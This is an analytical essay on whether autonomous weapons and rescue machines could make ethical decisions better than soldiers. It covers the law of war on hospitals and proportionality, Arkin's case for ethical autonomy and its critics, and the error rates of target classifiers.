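# Could Autonomous Machines Make Ethical Decisions Better than People, and What Would Ethical Control of Them Require?

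## The question and the ideas it rests on

An autonomous system is a machine that, once given a task, selects and carries out actions without further human input. Some of those actions are ethically loaded, meaning that they can seriously harm or save people and that moral or legal norms govern them. The usual examples are choosing whom to attack and whom to rescue. Since the mid-2000s, engineers, lawyers and philosophers have argued over whether machines could make such decisions better than people. They have also argued over ethical control, which covers the rules, software, orders and supervision that keep an autonomous system's actions within ethical limits.

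### Two choices, and three things "better" could mean

Suppose a military drone has found six people with rifles beside a hospital. They could be enemy fighters using the building as cover, or they could be the hospital's guards. Under international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, a hospital keeps its protection even if it has armed guards. *The protection of hospitals during armed conflicts*, a guide from the International Committee of the Red Cross, lists other things that do not remove that protection, such as wounded fighters on the wards. The protection ends if the hospital is used for an "act harmful to the enemy", such as serving as an observation post, a weapons depot or a shelter for able-bodied fighters. An attacker in doubt must presume that the hospital is not being used this way.

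Even real misuse does not settle the matter. Rao and Breitegger (2025), in *Reaffirming IHL's specific protection of hospitals*, set out what has to follow. The attacker gives a warning, with a time limit where that is appropriate, and may go further only if the other side ignores it. The attacker must then check that the building counts as a military objective, and must still weigh the harm to patients and try to reduce it. (If the six are simply fighters in the street outside, the attacker may in principle target them, but the weighing still applies.)

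Suppose an unmanned rescue boat can reach only one of two swimmers in time. The nearer one is an adult with a 90 per cent chance of surviving if the boat goes there. The other is a child, farther out, with a 50 per cent chance if the boat goes there instead. Nallur (2020), in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, similarly asks whether an emergency vehicle's system should favour a wounded adult who is more likely to recover or attend to children first, whatever their condition.

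For either machine, choosing better than a trained person might mean causing less harm: fewer dead patients and bystanders over a hundred encounters like the one at the hospital, or more swimmers alive at the end of the season. By that measure, the boat goes to the adult, because 0.9 expected survivors is more than 0.5. Choosing better might instead mean breaking the applicable rules less often. The drone would then do better if it attacked fewer guards and skipped fewer warnings, and the boat would have to turn towards the child if its rescue service had a children-first rule. Or it might mean acting for good reasons, so that the drone holds fire because there are patients inside, and the boat picks a swimmer to save a life, not because the camera can detect that swimmer's brighter jacket more easily.

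Causing fewer deaths, obeying the law and acting for ethical reasons do not always go together. For example, enemy spotters on a hospital roof might be directing shells onto a town. If a drone strikes at once, it kills the spotters and one nurse. If it warns first, the spotters move to a hill and direct shells that kill thirty townspeople. The immediate strike causes fewer deaths, but it is unlawful. Rao and Breitegger explain that an attacker cannot waive the warning for a hospital on grounds of military necessity, and may not attack the hospital at all once the harmful acts stop. A second drone might comply with the law by giving the warning, but only because a technician left it in a training mode that broadcasts one before every run, which has nothing to do with protecting patients.

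Outcomes and rules can conflict outside the law on hospitals too. According to *Proportionality and Necessity* (2014), just war theory, the traditional theory of the morality of war, can forbid the tactic with the best outcome if that tactic targets civilians. So anyone who claims that machines would do better has to specify what they mean by "better", because each meaning requires different evidence. Casualty figures are evidence about harm, but they can't show whether a particular strike was lawful, and neither casualty figures nor a legal review can show why the machine did what it did.

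### Autonomy and the rules of war

Nallur defines autonomy as effective decision-making power over goals that influences some action in the real world. By that definition, traffic lights that adjust their own timings to the flow of cars have some autonomy. The term does not imply free will in this debate. In *Why Machine Ethics?*, Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) postponed the question of whether a machine could be genuinely autonomous or ethical. They took the engineering problem to be getting machines to act as if they were moral agents.

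The first rule an armed machine must follow is distinction, which allows a party to a conflict to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. According to the ICRC's *Main IHL rules governing hostilities* (2017), an object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A civilian train can become one by carrying weapons. Civilians themselves lose protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities, which the ICRC defines with a three-part test. The act must be likely to cause a certain level of harm, there must be a direct causal link between the act and the harm, and the person must have designed the act to help one side and hurt the other. The last condition depends on the person's purpose, which a camera does not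 record. Yordanova adds in *Artificial Intelligence and Armed Conflicts* that fighting has moved into cities and that private contractors now do work that soldiers used to do, so people often find the distinction hard to make too.

Proportionality applies once the target is lawful. Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck (2012) give the customary rule in *Proportionality in Attack (Rule 14)*. It prohibits an attack if the incidental harm to civilians and civilian property that "may be expected" would be excessive compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage" the attacker anticipates. The rule doesn't specify how much civilian harm a given military advantage can justify. Because it depends on expected rather than actual results, a reckless strike can breach it without killing anyone, while a careful strike that goes badly may not breach it. As precautions, attackers must also do everything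 feasible to verify the target, choose means that reduce civilian harm, and refrain from attacking if the harm looks excessive.

Rules of engagement are a military's own orders on when and how its members may use force, and they can be stricter than the law. For example, an army might order its troops to hold fire whenever civilians are present, except in unmistakable self-defence. Luban (2011), in *Risk Taking and Force Protection*, gives a reason to settle such matters at headquarters, where an officer is calmer than a soldier under fire and doesn't have the soldier's natural reason to put his or her own life first.

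### Double effect and double intention

Distinction and proportionality together let an attacker kill civilians knowingly, so long as the attacker does not aim at them and the expected harm is not excessive. A common moral defence of that permission is the doctrine of double effect, whose introduction the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* credits to Thomas Aquinas's discussion of self-defence. On the usual formulation, an act with a good and a bad effect is permissible if four conditions hold:

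- the act itself is good or at least neutral;
- the agent intends the good effect and not the bad one;
- the bad effect is not the means to the good one;
- the good effect is weighty enough to justify allowing the bad one.

The standard example compares two bombers. One bombs civilians to break the enemy's will. The other bombs a military target, foreseeing that civilians nearby will die. The doctrine condemns the first and can permit the second, even if both kill the same number of people.

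Michael Walzer argued in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) that not intending civilian deaths was not enough. Luban explains the worry that a soldier could escape blame just by narrowing what he intends, without changing what he does. Walzer's remedy, now known as double intention, requires the attacker to intend both to hit the target and to avoid harming civilians, and to show the second intention in action, including by accepting risk. Walzer gives the example of Frank Richards, a First World War soldier ordered to throw grenades into French cellars in case Germans were hiding there. Richards shouted a warning first so that any civilians could come out, even though any German soldiers inside could have come out shooting.

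The philosopher Jeff McMahan describes the dominant view in the just war tradition as requiring combatants to accept the greater risk "up to a certain point", and says that point is disputed. The point isn't fixed in law either. Luban argues that it depends on what "feasible" means and on how much weight an army may give to its own soldiers' safety as a military advantage. Whether the civilians' nationality matters is also disputed. Asa Kasher and Amos Yadlin argued in 2005 that a state should put its soldiers' lives ahead of those of foreign civilians outside its effective control. Walzer and Avishai Margalit replied with a series of imagined hostage rescues that differ only in the hostages' nationality and opinions, and held that soldiers must take the same risks in all of them. Luban sides with Walzer, and I think it is hard to dispute the legal point that the laws of war do not distinguish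 between civilians by nationality.

An unmanned machine changes this dispute because a closer look risks equipment rather than a life. Luban assumed that attacking from a distance is less discriminating than going in close, but he set aside drones with "science-fiction capabilities" that might reverse this. A drone that could fly down for a second look at the six people by the hospital would roughly fit that exception.

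It is less clear what intention means in a machine. Intention is hard to judge even in people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites research by Joshua Knobe in which people were more likely to call a result intentional when they disapproved of it. Double intention has an advantage here because most of it concerns conduct. Engineers can require a machine to look again, warn, wait and break off an attack, whatever they believe about its inner life, while the commander who ordered the attack still sets its aim.

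### Kinds of ethical machine, and ways to build one

In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, the philosopher James Moor sorts machines by how far ethics enters into their workings. An ethical impact agent is any machine whose actions have ethical consequences, whether or not anyone intended them. His example is Qatar's robotic camel jockeys, which reduced the exploitation of children as riders. An implicit ethical agent has safety or security built into its design, like a cash machine that checks the balance before paying out. An explicit ethical agent identifies ethically relevant information and works out what to do, including when principles conflict. Full ethical agents also have consciousness, intentionality and free will, and normal adult humans are the prime example.

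A drone that only films the hospital is an ethical impact agent. It becomes an implicit ethical agent if it is given a map that disables its weapons within 500 metres of any known hospital. To be an explicit one, it would have to work out whether the six people are guards and what follows if they are. Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, allowed that the difference between implicit and explicit agents may sometimes be a matter of degree, and a map with enough exceptions written into it would be an example. Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020), in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, object that Moor never defines a moral agent, which leaves open whether an autopilot is an agent at all.

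Moor thought explicit agents were the right target for research, and described them as acting "from" ethics and not merely "according to" it. Acting from ethics is "better" in the good-reasons sense. Moor answered the objection that a machine without consciousness cannot really do ethics by pointing to chess programs, which play well without consciousness because they have the right information and process it well. The comparison supports the claim that machines could be competent at ethics more than the claim that they could act for good reasons, because people judge a chess program mainly by how well it plays.

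Moor proposed testing the robot by asking it to justify its decisions and comparing its justifications with those of good human decision-makers. This test looks weaker now that language models write fluent justifications for all sorts of decisions, because a persuasive justification may not describe what produced the choice. Language models are AI systems that learn from large amounts of text to produce text, and they can direct tools or robots. Moor also recognized that a robot's competence is not always enough reason to let it decide. Someone could reasonably want to choose her own next meal even if a robot were able to choose it for her.

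Approaches to building such a machine are usually divided into top-down, bottom-up and hybrid, a division that goes back to *Artificial Morality* (Allen, Smit and Wallach, 2005). *Implementing moral decision making faculties in computers and robots* (Wallach, 2007) defines a top-down design as one in which an ethical theory or set of rules determines how the system evaluates each course of action. Examples include utilitarianism and Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. The designers then have to resolve conflicts between rules, make sure the system has adequate information, and decide which rules are hard constraints that must never be broken and which are soft ones that can give way to other goals. Allen and colleagues add that some principles cannot be computed effectively, because the consequences of any action are essentially limitless.

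A bottom-up design starts from learning or simulated evolution, in which the system tries things and its designers reward what they approve of. Wallach objected in 2007 that this is very slow and that nobody knows quite what goal to set. The training of language models has made the first objection largely obsolete. The second still stands, and so does a doubt raised by Allen and colleagues that moral development is not very reliable even in children.

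Hybrid systems combine the two approaches. Nallur describes a medical program from 2006 that began with established principles of biomedical ethics and derived more general rules from training cases. If a patient refused an antibiotic that might save their life, the program advised the nurse to try again to change the patient's mind. The nurse was free to ignore this advice, and the developers never tried the program with real users.

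### Where the work began, and the parts of ethical control

Machine ethics became a field in the mid-2000s, with a symposium in 2005 and papers by Allen, Wallach and Moor. By 2020 Tolmeijer and colleagues could find 49 papers describing 48 ethical machines, some of which existed only as designs. Military work began in 2006, when the roboticist Ronald Arkin of Georgia Tech won a three-year, $300,000 grant from the US Army Research Office, as Communications of the ACM reported. The grant funded a survey of military people, roboticists and policy makers in the first year, design in the second, and building and testing a prototype in the third. In *Governing lethal behavior*, Arkin (2008) called the design an "ethical control and reasoning system". It was based on the hypothesis that robots could behave more ethically on the battlefield than humans currently can. The US Naval Postgraduate School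 has since used "ethical control" for its own work, which centres on the orders a commander gives before a mission.

The drone at the hospital would need most of the parts of ethical control developed so far. It must first recognise the facts the rules depend on, such as a red cross on a roof or a guard's uniform. Someone must turn the principles into constraints, which are machine-readable rules that forbid or require an action under stated conditions. An ethical governor checks each proposed action against the constraints and blocks or changes those that fail. A consequence engine, which matters more for the rescue boat, simulates the outcome of each possible action and ranks the actions by predicted harm. A mission order is a structured list of tasks and limits, readable by people and machines, that a commander approves in advance. Language models may supply learned judgement where written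 rules give no answer. People supervise the system while it operates, and meaningful human control requires them to have enough understanding, time and power over it to be answerable for what it does. Testing then compares the machine with a human baseline, which is the measured performance of people on the same decisions.

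## Where people fail and why machines might do better

Arkin's hypothesis that robots could behave more ethically than soldiers is as much about soldiers as about robots. He argued for both halves of it in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010). The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Wars will continue, and armies will use autonomous robots in them.
2. Soldiers often break the laws of war, and it is unrealistic to expect ordinary people to keep to them in combat, even with training.
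3. Engineers can build robots that lack the weaknesses behind many of these violations, and that sense and process more than a person can.
4. Such robots could therefore follow the laws of war better than soldiers do in comparable circumstances, though not perfectly.
5. Better compliance would mean fewer dead civilians and less destroyed property.

Arkin concludes that the goal is worth pursuing vigorously. In a later essay, *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, he adds that if robots reached this standard, there might be a moral duty to use them. By "better" he means more lawful and therefore less harmful, so his argument doesn't require robots to act for good reasons.

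He gives six reasons for thinking that robots could outperform soldiers:

- A robot doesn't have to protect itself, so it can hold fire when it is unsure what it is looking at, and a commander can sacrifice it.
- Its sensors may come to detect more than a soldier can, for example with radar that penetrates walls.
- Its designers can leave out fear, anger and frustration.
- It need not be prone to "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress fit new information to what they already believe.
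- It can combine information from many sources faster than a person can before firing.
- In a mixed team, it could monitor everyone's conduct and report violations, and its presence alone might prevent some.

### What the Army's survey measured

Arkin's most detailed evidence about soldiers comes from a survey of American troops in Iraq, the U.S. Army's *Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT) IV Operation Iraqi Freedom 05-07* (2006). It mainly covered mental health, but the commander of the multinational force asked the team to add questions on battlefield ethics for the first time in the series. *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings Released* (Harben, 2007) gives the sample as 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines.

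The following year's report, the U.S. Army's *Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT) V* (2008), describes the ethics questions. Five covered attitudes, five conduct, six willingness to report a comrade, and five training. Respondents rated the attitude statements on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and said how often the conduct had happened, from "never" to "five or more times".

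Some of the answers appear below. They come from Arkin's article and news accounts at the time: Wood's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings* (2007), the Los Angeles Times' *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health*, and Reuters reporting.

| Answer | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that noncombatants should be treated with dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
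| Would allow torture to save a comrade's life | 41% | 44% |
| Would report a comrade for killing or injuring an innocent person | 55% | 40% |
| Would report a comrade for needlessly damaging private property | 43% | 30% |
| Had faced ethical situations in which they did not know how to respond | 28% | 31% |

About 10 per cent of soldiers and marines reported mistreating noncombatants, by damaging property or hitting or kicking someone when it was not necessary. Just under 10 per cent said their unit modified the rules of engagement to accomplish the mission. According to Harben, such mistreatment was almost twice as common among soldiers who were very angry, had seen a lot of combat or showed signs of a mental health problem when screened.

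That last finding supports Arkin's argument most, because it links misconduct to states that a robot would not have. The U.S. Army's 2008 report repeated the analysis on new data and tested whether the link arose only because troubled soldiers spend more time off base among civilians. The link held among soldiers with the same hours off base, where 19.1 per cent of those who screened positive reported needlessly damaging property, compared with 9.9 per cent of the rest.

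The attitude figures are weaker evidence than they look. The questions used a five-point scale, so some of the 53 per cent of soldiers who did not agree with the statement about dignity may have chosen the middle option rather than rejected it. Nobody had validated the ethics questions. Local leaders and medical staff chose the respondents, mostly from front-line companies, so the sample was not random and the percentages do not describe the whole force. The 2008 report also notes that research in social psychology finds only a weak direct link between attitudes and behaviour, and it concentrates its analysis on what soldiers said they had done.

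Wood reports that when Major General Gale Pollock, the Army's acting surgeon general, presented the results, she said that the troops who had such thoughts had not acted on them, and she credited their leaders and training. But one in ten respondents had admitted to some mistreatment. Self-reports can't establish that the rest did nothing wrong, since people may hide misconduct even in an anonymous survey.

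A bigger problem is that the survey did not measure how often soldiers shot the wrong person, which is the decision Arkin wants to improve. Its five conduct questions were about insults, property damage, hitting or kicking, and modifying or ignoring the rules of engagement. The survey supports the claim that anger and strain make soldiers behave worse, but it gives no error rate to compare a robot's against.

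Human conduct can change too. *Engaged Leadership and Battlefield Ethics*, a study of soldiers' conduct, identifies low levels of training and poor unit discipline as key indicators of misconduct. Armies can work on both, but the evidence that they succeed is mixed. In 2007 soldiers rated their ethics training as more adequate than in 2006, and fewer said that their unit modified the rules of engagement (7.4 per cent, down from 10 per cent after adjustment for differences between the samples). Their reports of insults, damage and violence hardly changed, which gives some support to Arkin's doubts about training.

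Arkin also cites S.L.A. Marshall's 1947 figures, which historians dispute. Of 400 American soldiers interviewed in the Second World War, only 15 per cent had fired at enemy positions during an engagement, although 80 per cent had the opportunity. Even if the figures were right, they would show soldiers failing to fight, which is a different failing from killing civilians.

### Scenario fulfilment and the USS *Vincennes*

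In 1988 an American warship, the USS *Vincennes*, shot down an Iranian passenger jet, killing all 290 people on board. Arkin attributes the mistake partly to scenario fulfilment. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller discusses the same case in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), drawing on a study by Chien Wen Chia. The captain had tentatively decided that the approaching aircraft was hostile. Before the ship fired, crew members thought more than once that the aircraft might be civilian, but the captain did not act on that possibility. The first guess shaped how later information was interpreted, and information that did not fit had too little effect.

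An experiment with operators of the Army's Patriot air defence system isolated a similar effect. The operators watched aircraft whose movements gave conflicting signs of whether they were friend or foe. The order of the signs logically should not have mattered, but when the researchers changed it, the operators made more errors if the misleading sign came early.

Heller finds the same pattern in more recent strikes. In 2015 American forces mistook a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Afghanistan for a Taliban base and attacked it, killing dozens of civilians. They treated a distinctive type of arch on the building as confirmation because a nearby Taliban base had one too, although arches are common in the region. In 2021 an American drone strike on a car in an Afghan compound killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The military had been expecting a suicide attack in that location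 from a car of the same make and model. The operators saw people moving unexpectedly in the compound but discounted it.

A machine could avoid this, but only if its designers build it to give each piece of evidence the same weight whatever order it arrives in, and to keep a running estimate of how likely it is that the aircraft is civilian. A program that labels a contact "hostile" early on and then lets the label affect how it interprets later signals would repeat the captain's mistake. So would one that accepted as fact an intelligence report that the hospital was a Taliban base. Arkin rightly claims only that robots "need not be vulnerable" to the problem. Designers still have to build in the protection, and testers have to check that it works.

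### Heller's objection to the idealised soldier

Critics of autonomous weapons often say that machines lack the human understanding the law requires. Human Rights Watch gives the example of a frightened mother whose children are playing with toy guns near a soldier. It argues that a human soldier could recognise the mother's fear and the children's game and hold fire.

Heller replies that the critics have imagined an ideal soldier. To spare the children, the soldier must read the mother's face as frightened rather than angry, see that the boys are playing, infer that they are not taking part in the fighting, and lower the weapon in time to avoid firing in self-defence. Heller then describes a more realistic soldier, a new recruit who has been awake for 36 hours, is terrified of dying and has recently seen a close friend killed. Faced with boys of fifteen, who are old enough to be a real threat,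 this soldier may well shoot.

Heller supports this with psychological research. In simulations, police officers who had to decide quickly whether to shoot were far more likely to shoot an unarmed Black suspect by mistake than an unarmed white one. American military cadets mistook tools for guns more often after seeing pictures of Middle Eastern men in traditional clothing. Students were more likely to think other people were holding guns if they were holding one themselves. After 49 minutes of a mentally demanding task, soldiers were 16 per cent more likely to shoot at a target they should have left alone. In a Norwegian study, 59 per cent of severely sleep-deprived cadets were prepared to obey if told to fire on people who might not have been combatants. Lack of sleep is normal on deployment. Soldiers in Iraq in 2007 told the U.S. Army they averaged 5.6 hours of sleep a day.

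Most of this research took place in laboratories or on training grounds, so it shows that these conditions worsen people's decisions but not how many civilians soldiers kill as a result. It still defeats an argument that takes the rested, unprejudiced soldier as the standard. Heller accepts that machines will never read minds as humans do, and that this human ability could be decisive in some situations, such as the one with the children.

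The evidence about people can't support Heller's other conclusion, that it is "only a matter of time" before autonomous weapon systems (AWS) comply with the law better than soldiers ever will. Heller rightly distinguishes between being able to decide accurately and actually doing so. The same distinction applies to machines, since one that performs well in a demonstration may not do so when it faces smoke, jamming or enemy deception. In a reply to Heller, Bo (2025) rejects the whole "Humans vs. AWS" comparison and disputes the claim that such weapons will achieve unprecedented accuracy.

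Heller insists that autonomous weapons do not really decide anything, because they carry out targeting rules that people have programmed. If so, human weaknesses can still affect targeting, since a programmer's stereotypes can get into the rules or the examples from which the system learns. The risk is reduced because programmers are not under fire, they can sleep before making a decision, and other people can check their work. Luban's reason for settling rules of engagement at headquarters applies here too. But any prejudice that the checks miss is copied to every machine that runs the program.

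### How much of the benefit needs a machine to decide

Military supporters of autonomy make a more practical case. In *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons*, Deptula, a retired US Air Force general, argues that better guidance allows smaller explosive charges, that automatic target recognition avoids the errors people make when tired, stressed or hurried, and that uncrewed aircraft can watch a target for longer before anyone has to act. When Deptula commanded the operation that enforced a no-fly zone over northern Iraq, the Iraqi military had placed anti-aircraft weapons next to protected sites. He had his forces attack the weapons with bombs that contained no explosive, because explosive ones would have been unlawful there.

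The inert bombs are a good example of careful force, but human commanders and pilots used them, and precision made the difference. Deptula also wants autonomy to shorten the time between finding a target and attacking it, because he thinks faster victories save lives. This is in some tension with the benefit of a longer look at the target. The same aircraft can offer both speed and a longer look, and a commander under pressure may well choose speed. He also argues that autonomous weapons cannot be indiscriminate, because by definition they select targets. That doesn't follow, since a weapon can select targets badly.

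The distinction between removing the person from the battlefield and removing the person from the decision matters for most of Arkin's six reasons. A remotely piloted drone already has no life to protect, and its pilot can hold fire at no personal risk. Better sensors and faster combination of information can help a person who makes the final decision. Monitoring does not even require an armed robot, since a camera could do much of it. (Given how many soldiers would not report a comrade, independent monitoring might be one of the most useful items on the list. It would still depend on commanders who act on the reports, and Arkin himself describes commanders in Vietnam who regarded the laws of war as unnecessary and unrealistic.)

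Autonomy adds narrower benefits. It takes a possibly angry, tired or stubborn person out of the last step, and it lets a machine act when there is no time for a person to respond or carry on if the enemy jams the radio link. The 2021 strike in Afghanistan suggests that taking the person out of the last step has some value. The drone's operators were not at risk from the car, but their side still misread what it saw, so removing the need for self-protection had not removed scenario fulfilment.

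Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, draws on direct experience to reach a different conclusion. In August 2009, Ramos was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan, twenty hours into a twenty-seven-hour firefight. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was tracking the patrol and closing in. The platoon's snipers reported seeing enemy movement through their scopes, the machine-gun team confirmed it, and Ramos authorised them to fire. They fired on the wrong location and wounded two Rangers, one of whom nearly lost his sight.

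Ramos thinks an AI system that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome, but still wants a person to make the decision. The article accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is little to confuse them. It argues that in close combat on the ground, machines calculate probabilities but cannot judge intent or context.

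The story is good evidence for giving commanders better information, but it offers little support for the claim that machines could never make such decisions, which Ramos bases on a general view of what computation can do. Ramos had experienced troops, air support and good communications, and human judgement still failed. A machine working from the same reports might have failed too, because they all pointed to the same conclusion. To prevent the mistake, it would have needed other information, such as reliable positions for every friendly soldier, and with that information a warning to Ramos might have been enough. Experiments are needed to compare how well machines and people recognise targets.

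### Real soldiers and hoped-for machines

Arkin compares soldiers as they have behaved with robots as they might one day be. His evidence about soldiers comes from surveys, court cases and histories of atrocities, while for robots he offers a prediction, introduced with the words "it may be anticipated, despite the current state of the art". A fair comparison would either test actual soldiers and an actual machine in the same situations or allow for improvement on both sides, including soldiers with better training, more sleep and machines to advise them.

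Arkin is more careful about this than some who cite him. In the later essay, he describes his work as "baby-steps", with a prototype tested only in simulation. He considers better-than-human compliance "ultimately attainable", but "not soon and not easily". He envisions robots working alongside soldiers in narrow military situations, more in wars between states than in counterinsurgency. He also supported a moratorium on such weapons until they could meet international standards. The possible duty to use them depends on all these conditions.

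Even a machine that makes fewer mistakes than people on average could make many of them at once. Suppose that soldiers wrongly attack two hospitals in every hundred they encounter, and that a fleet of drones wrongly attacks one. The soldiers make mistakes for different reasons, such as exhaustion or a misread map. The drones share their software, so all their mistakes might come from a single fault, such as failing to recognise a red cross under snow. The drones do better over a year, but in one snowy week they might attack every hospital they encounter. The enemy could also discover and exploit the fault, for instance by luring the drones into attacking civilians.

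Shared software also lets engineers correct a fault in every drone with one update once they find it, whereas no army can retrain all its soldiers overnight. Whether this outweighs the risk of every drone having the same fault depends on how quickly somebody notices the fault and whether anyone has the power to ground the fleet until it is fixed.

### Deaths that begin before the trigger

Arkin's argument concentrates on the soldier who fires, but many decisions that kill civilians are made earlier. His own article includes evidence of this in a list by the scholar Hugo Slim of reasons why people kill civilians in war. The list includes revenge and recklessness, but also ethnic cleansing, punishing a population to make it comply, and killing civilians because it helps the war effort. Arkin comments that these ways of thinking are alien to artificial intelligence. That may be true, but people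 could still use machines for these purposes, and a government that wants to terrorise a population is unlikely to install software that forbids it.

*Crimes of Dispassion* also challenges the hope that machines without anger would kill less. According to the article, systematic violence has been a feature of colonial warfare, ethnic cleansing and genocide, some of the most destructive episodes in modern history. Killing on that scale takes organisation. Removing rage from individual soldiers would prevent some massacres, but not those that leaders plan calmly and that reluctant subordinates might have slowed down.

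Civilians can also die because of policy, even when no one intends to harm them. Global Policy Forum (2007), an advocacy group, accused American commanders in Iraq of setting very permissive rules of engagement that let troops at checkpoints open fire with little hesitation. A robot that followed those rules perfectly might shoot the same drivers. But the group said the rules were meant partly to minimise casualties among the troops. If there were no troops at the checkpoint, that reason would no longer apply and the commander could tighten the rules. Arkin's point about self-protection may therefore be more useful as a reason to change policy than as a way to improve individual decisions to shoot.

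Faulty intelligence causes a similar problem. Heller describes a hypothetical case from the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. A commander receives credible information that three enemy officials are driving to the border in a white Jeep with a black roof, and sends a drone. The drone destroys a Jeep that matches this description, but it is carrying civilians. Most of the cars in the area match too. An autonomous drone could identify the Jeep flawlessly and still kill the same people. The mistake was to treat a common car as a distinctive one, and the remedy is for a person or program to check how many such cars there are before anyone launches the drone.

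### Mercy and lawful restraint

People sometimes kill when they should not, but they also sometimes refrain from killing when the law would let them. Shany and Shereshevsky, in *Autonomous weapons and the significance of choosing not to use force* (2025), point out that international humanitarian law mostly prohibits and permits, and generally does not oblige anyone to attack. They describe the law as a ceiling on harm. Armies stay below it partly because soldiers hold back, whether out of compassion, political calculation or for no clear reason. They cite Walzer's stories of "naked soldiers", in which a soldier could lawfully shoot an enemy but chooses not to.

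An autonomous weapon that attacked every lawful target it found could comply with the law better than human soldiers do and still kill more people. Suppose a human unit meets a hundred enemy soldiers whom it may lawfully kill. It spares fifteen of them and kills five civilians by mistake, so ninety people die. A robotic unit spares nobody and kills one civilian by mistake, so a hundred and one people die. This example is consistent with Arkin's inference that better compliance would mean fewer civilian deaths, but it gives anyone who also counts enemy soldiers' lives a reason to hesitate.

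Heller argues that compassion is irrelevant to compliance with the law, that stress and anger in combat do more harm than compassion does good, and that compassion can itself lead to bad outcomes. The first point doesn't answer Shany and Shereshevsky's argument, which concerns restraint beyond what the law requires. The second could answer it, but only with an estimate of how often soldiers spare people. Such estimates are hard to make because reports rarely record decisions not to shoot an enemy.

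Designers could program some restraint into machines. Shany and Shereshevsky concede that this would weaken their argument, but they see few signs of plans to do it, and they worry that a machine that imitated human mercy might also imitate human cruelty. Imitation may not be necessary, because rules of engagement can already be stricter than the law. A commander could order a robot not to fire on enemy soldiers who are asleep or washing. Such an order would be more reliable than a frightened soldier's conscience, but it would cover only the cases the commander had thought of. In a case nobody foresaw, a person on the spot might have decided not to shoot.

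Shany and Shereshevsky do not think their argument justifies an absolute ban on autonomous weapons. They accept that a large enough reduction in suffering could outweigh both the loss of human choice and their separate worry about dignity. They also think their objections generally do not apply to systems that only recommend targets, because the person who receives the recommendation can still decide not to fire.

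## Recognising the facts on which a moral rule depends

A commander can order a robot not to fire on sleeping soldiers, and a programmer can forbid it to attack civilians. The robot can follow these rules only if it can identify who is asleep and who is a civilian. Its sensors can detect some of these facts directly, but it has to infer others from the readings.

### From a sensor reading to a decision

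A sensor measures things like heat, shape, movement and radar reflections. Software called a classifier compares the measurements with known patterns and attaches a class label, such as "truck" or "person with a rifle". It also produces a confidence value, which is an estimate of how likely the label is to be right. The machine acts only if that value is above a threshold, which somebody has to choose. (An ethical governor can use the same value as a reason to block an attack.)

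*Twenty Seconds to Comply* (Sparrow, 2015) suggests that a robot might pick out enemy troops by labelling as a soldier every human-sized heat signature within half a metre of a radar reflection typical of a firearm. That robot would give all six people beside the hospital the same label, whether they were fighters or guards. Even if its sensors worked perfectly, the label would mean only "person close to a gun", which is not the legal test.

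The classifier produces a false positive when it labels a non-combatant as a combatant, and a false negative when it misses a combatant. Raising the threshold reduces false positives and increases false negatives, so the right threshold depends on how bad each mistake is. Let *p* be the probability that a person is a combatant, *C* the harm of attacking a civilian and *M* the harm of sparing a combatant. Attacking has the lower expected harm only if *p* is greater than *C* / (*C* + *M*). If attacking a civilian is 99 times as bad as sparing a combatant, the threshold is 99 per cent.

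In a search for survivors, by contrast, missing a person is worse than raising a false alarm. If a drone over a flooded town sends a crew to a warm patch that turns out to be a dog, the crew loses a few minutes, but if the drone ignores a person, that person may die. If missing a person is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the crew should go whenever the chance of finding someone is above 1 per cent. The threshold should be higher if crews are scarce and each visit takes an hour, because false alarms then lead to deaths too.

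The formula's drawback in war is that a commander who thinks a particular combatant important enough can raise *M* until almost any threshold looks acceptable. The law doesn't set the threshold this way. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions presumes that a person is a civilian in case of doubt. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) describes the test as whether there are sufficient indicators to warrant an attack, and gives no percentage.

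### Why rare targets produce many mistakes

A classifier can have low error rates and still be wrong about most of the people it labels as combatants. Suppose a drone observes 10,000 people in a town, of whom 200 are combatants, and its classifier identifies 95 per cent of the combatants but also labels 2 per cent of the civilians as combatants. It correctly labels 190 combatants and wrongly labels 196 of the 9,800 civilians. Slightly more than half of the 386 people it labels as combatants are civilians.

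The same classifier does much better or worse as the share of combatants changes:

| Combatants among 10,000 people | Combatants labelled correctly | Civilians labelled as combatants | Civilians as a share of everyone labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 19 | about 200 | 91% |
| 200 | 190 | 196 | 51% |
| 2,000 | 1,900 | 160 | 8% |
| 5,000 | 4,750 | 100 | 2% |

If *p* is now the share of combatants in the population, *s* the share of them that the classifier finds and *f* the share of civilians it labels as combatants, the probability that a labelled person is a combatant is *sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). To get 95 per cent of the labels right in the town with 200 combatants, engineers would have to cut the false-positive rate from 2 per cent to about 0.1 per cent. *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* objects to critics who treat reliability as a simple measure, regardless of context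 and user. The table supports this objection, but it also means that a manufacturer's accuracy figure is of little use to a buyer who does not know where the weapon will operate.

A second sensor can help a great deal. If it had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, about 4 civilians would get the wrong label twice, while about 180 combatants would get the right label twice. But independence is hard to achieve, because a broom that looks like a rifle on one camera will probably look like one on the other.

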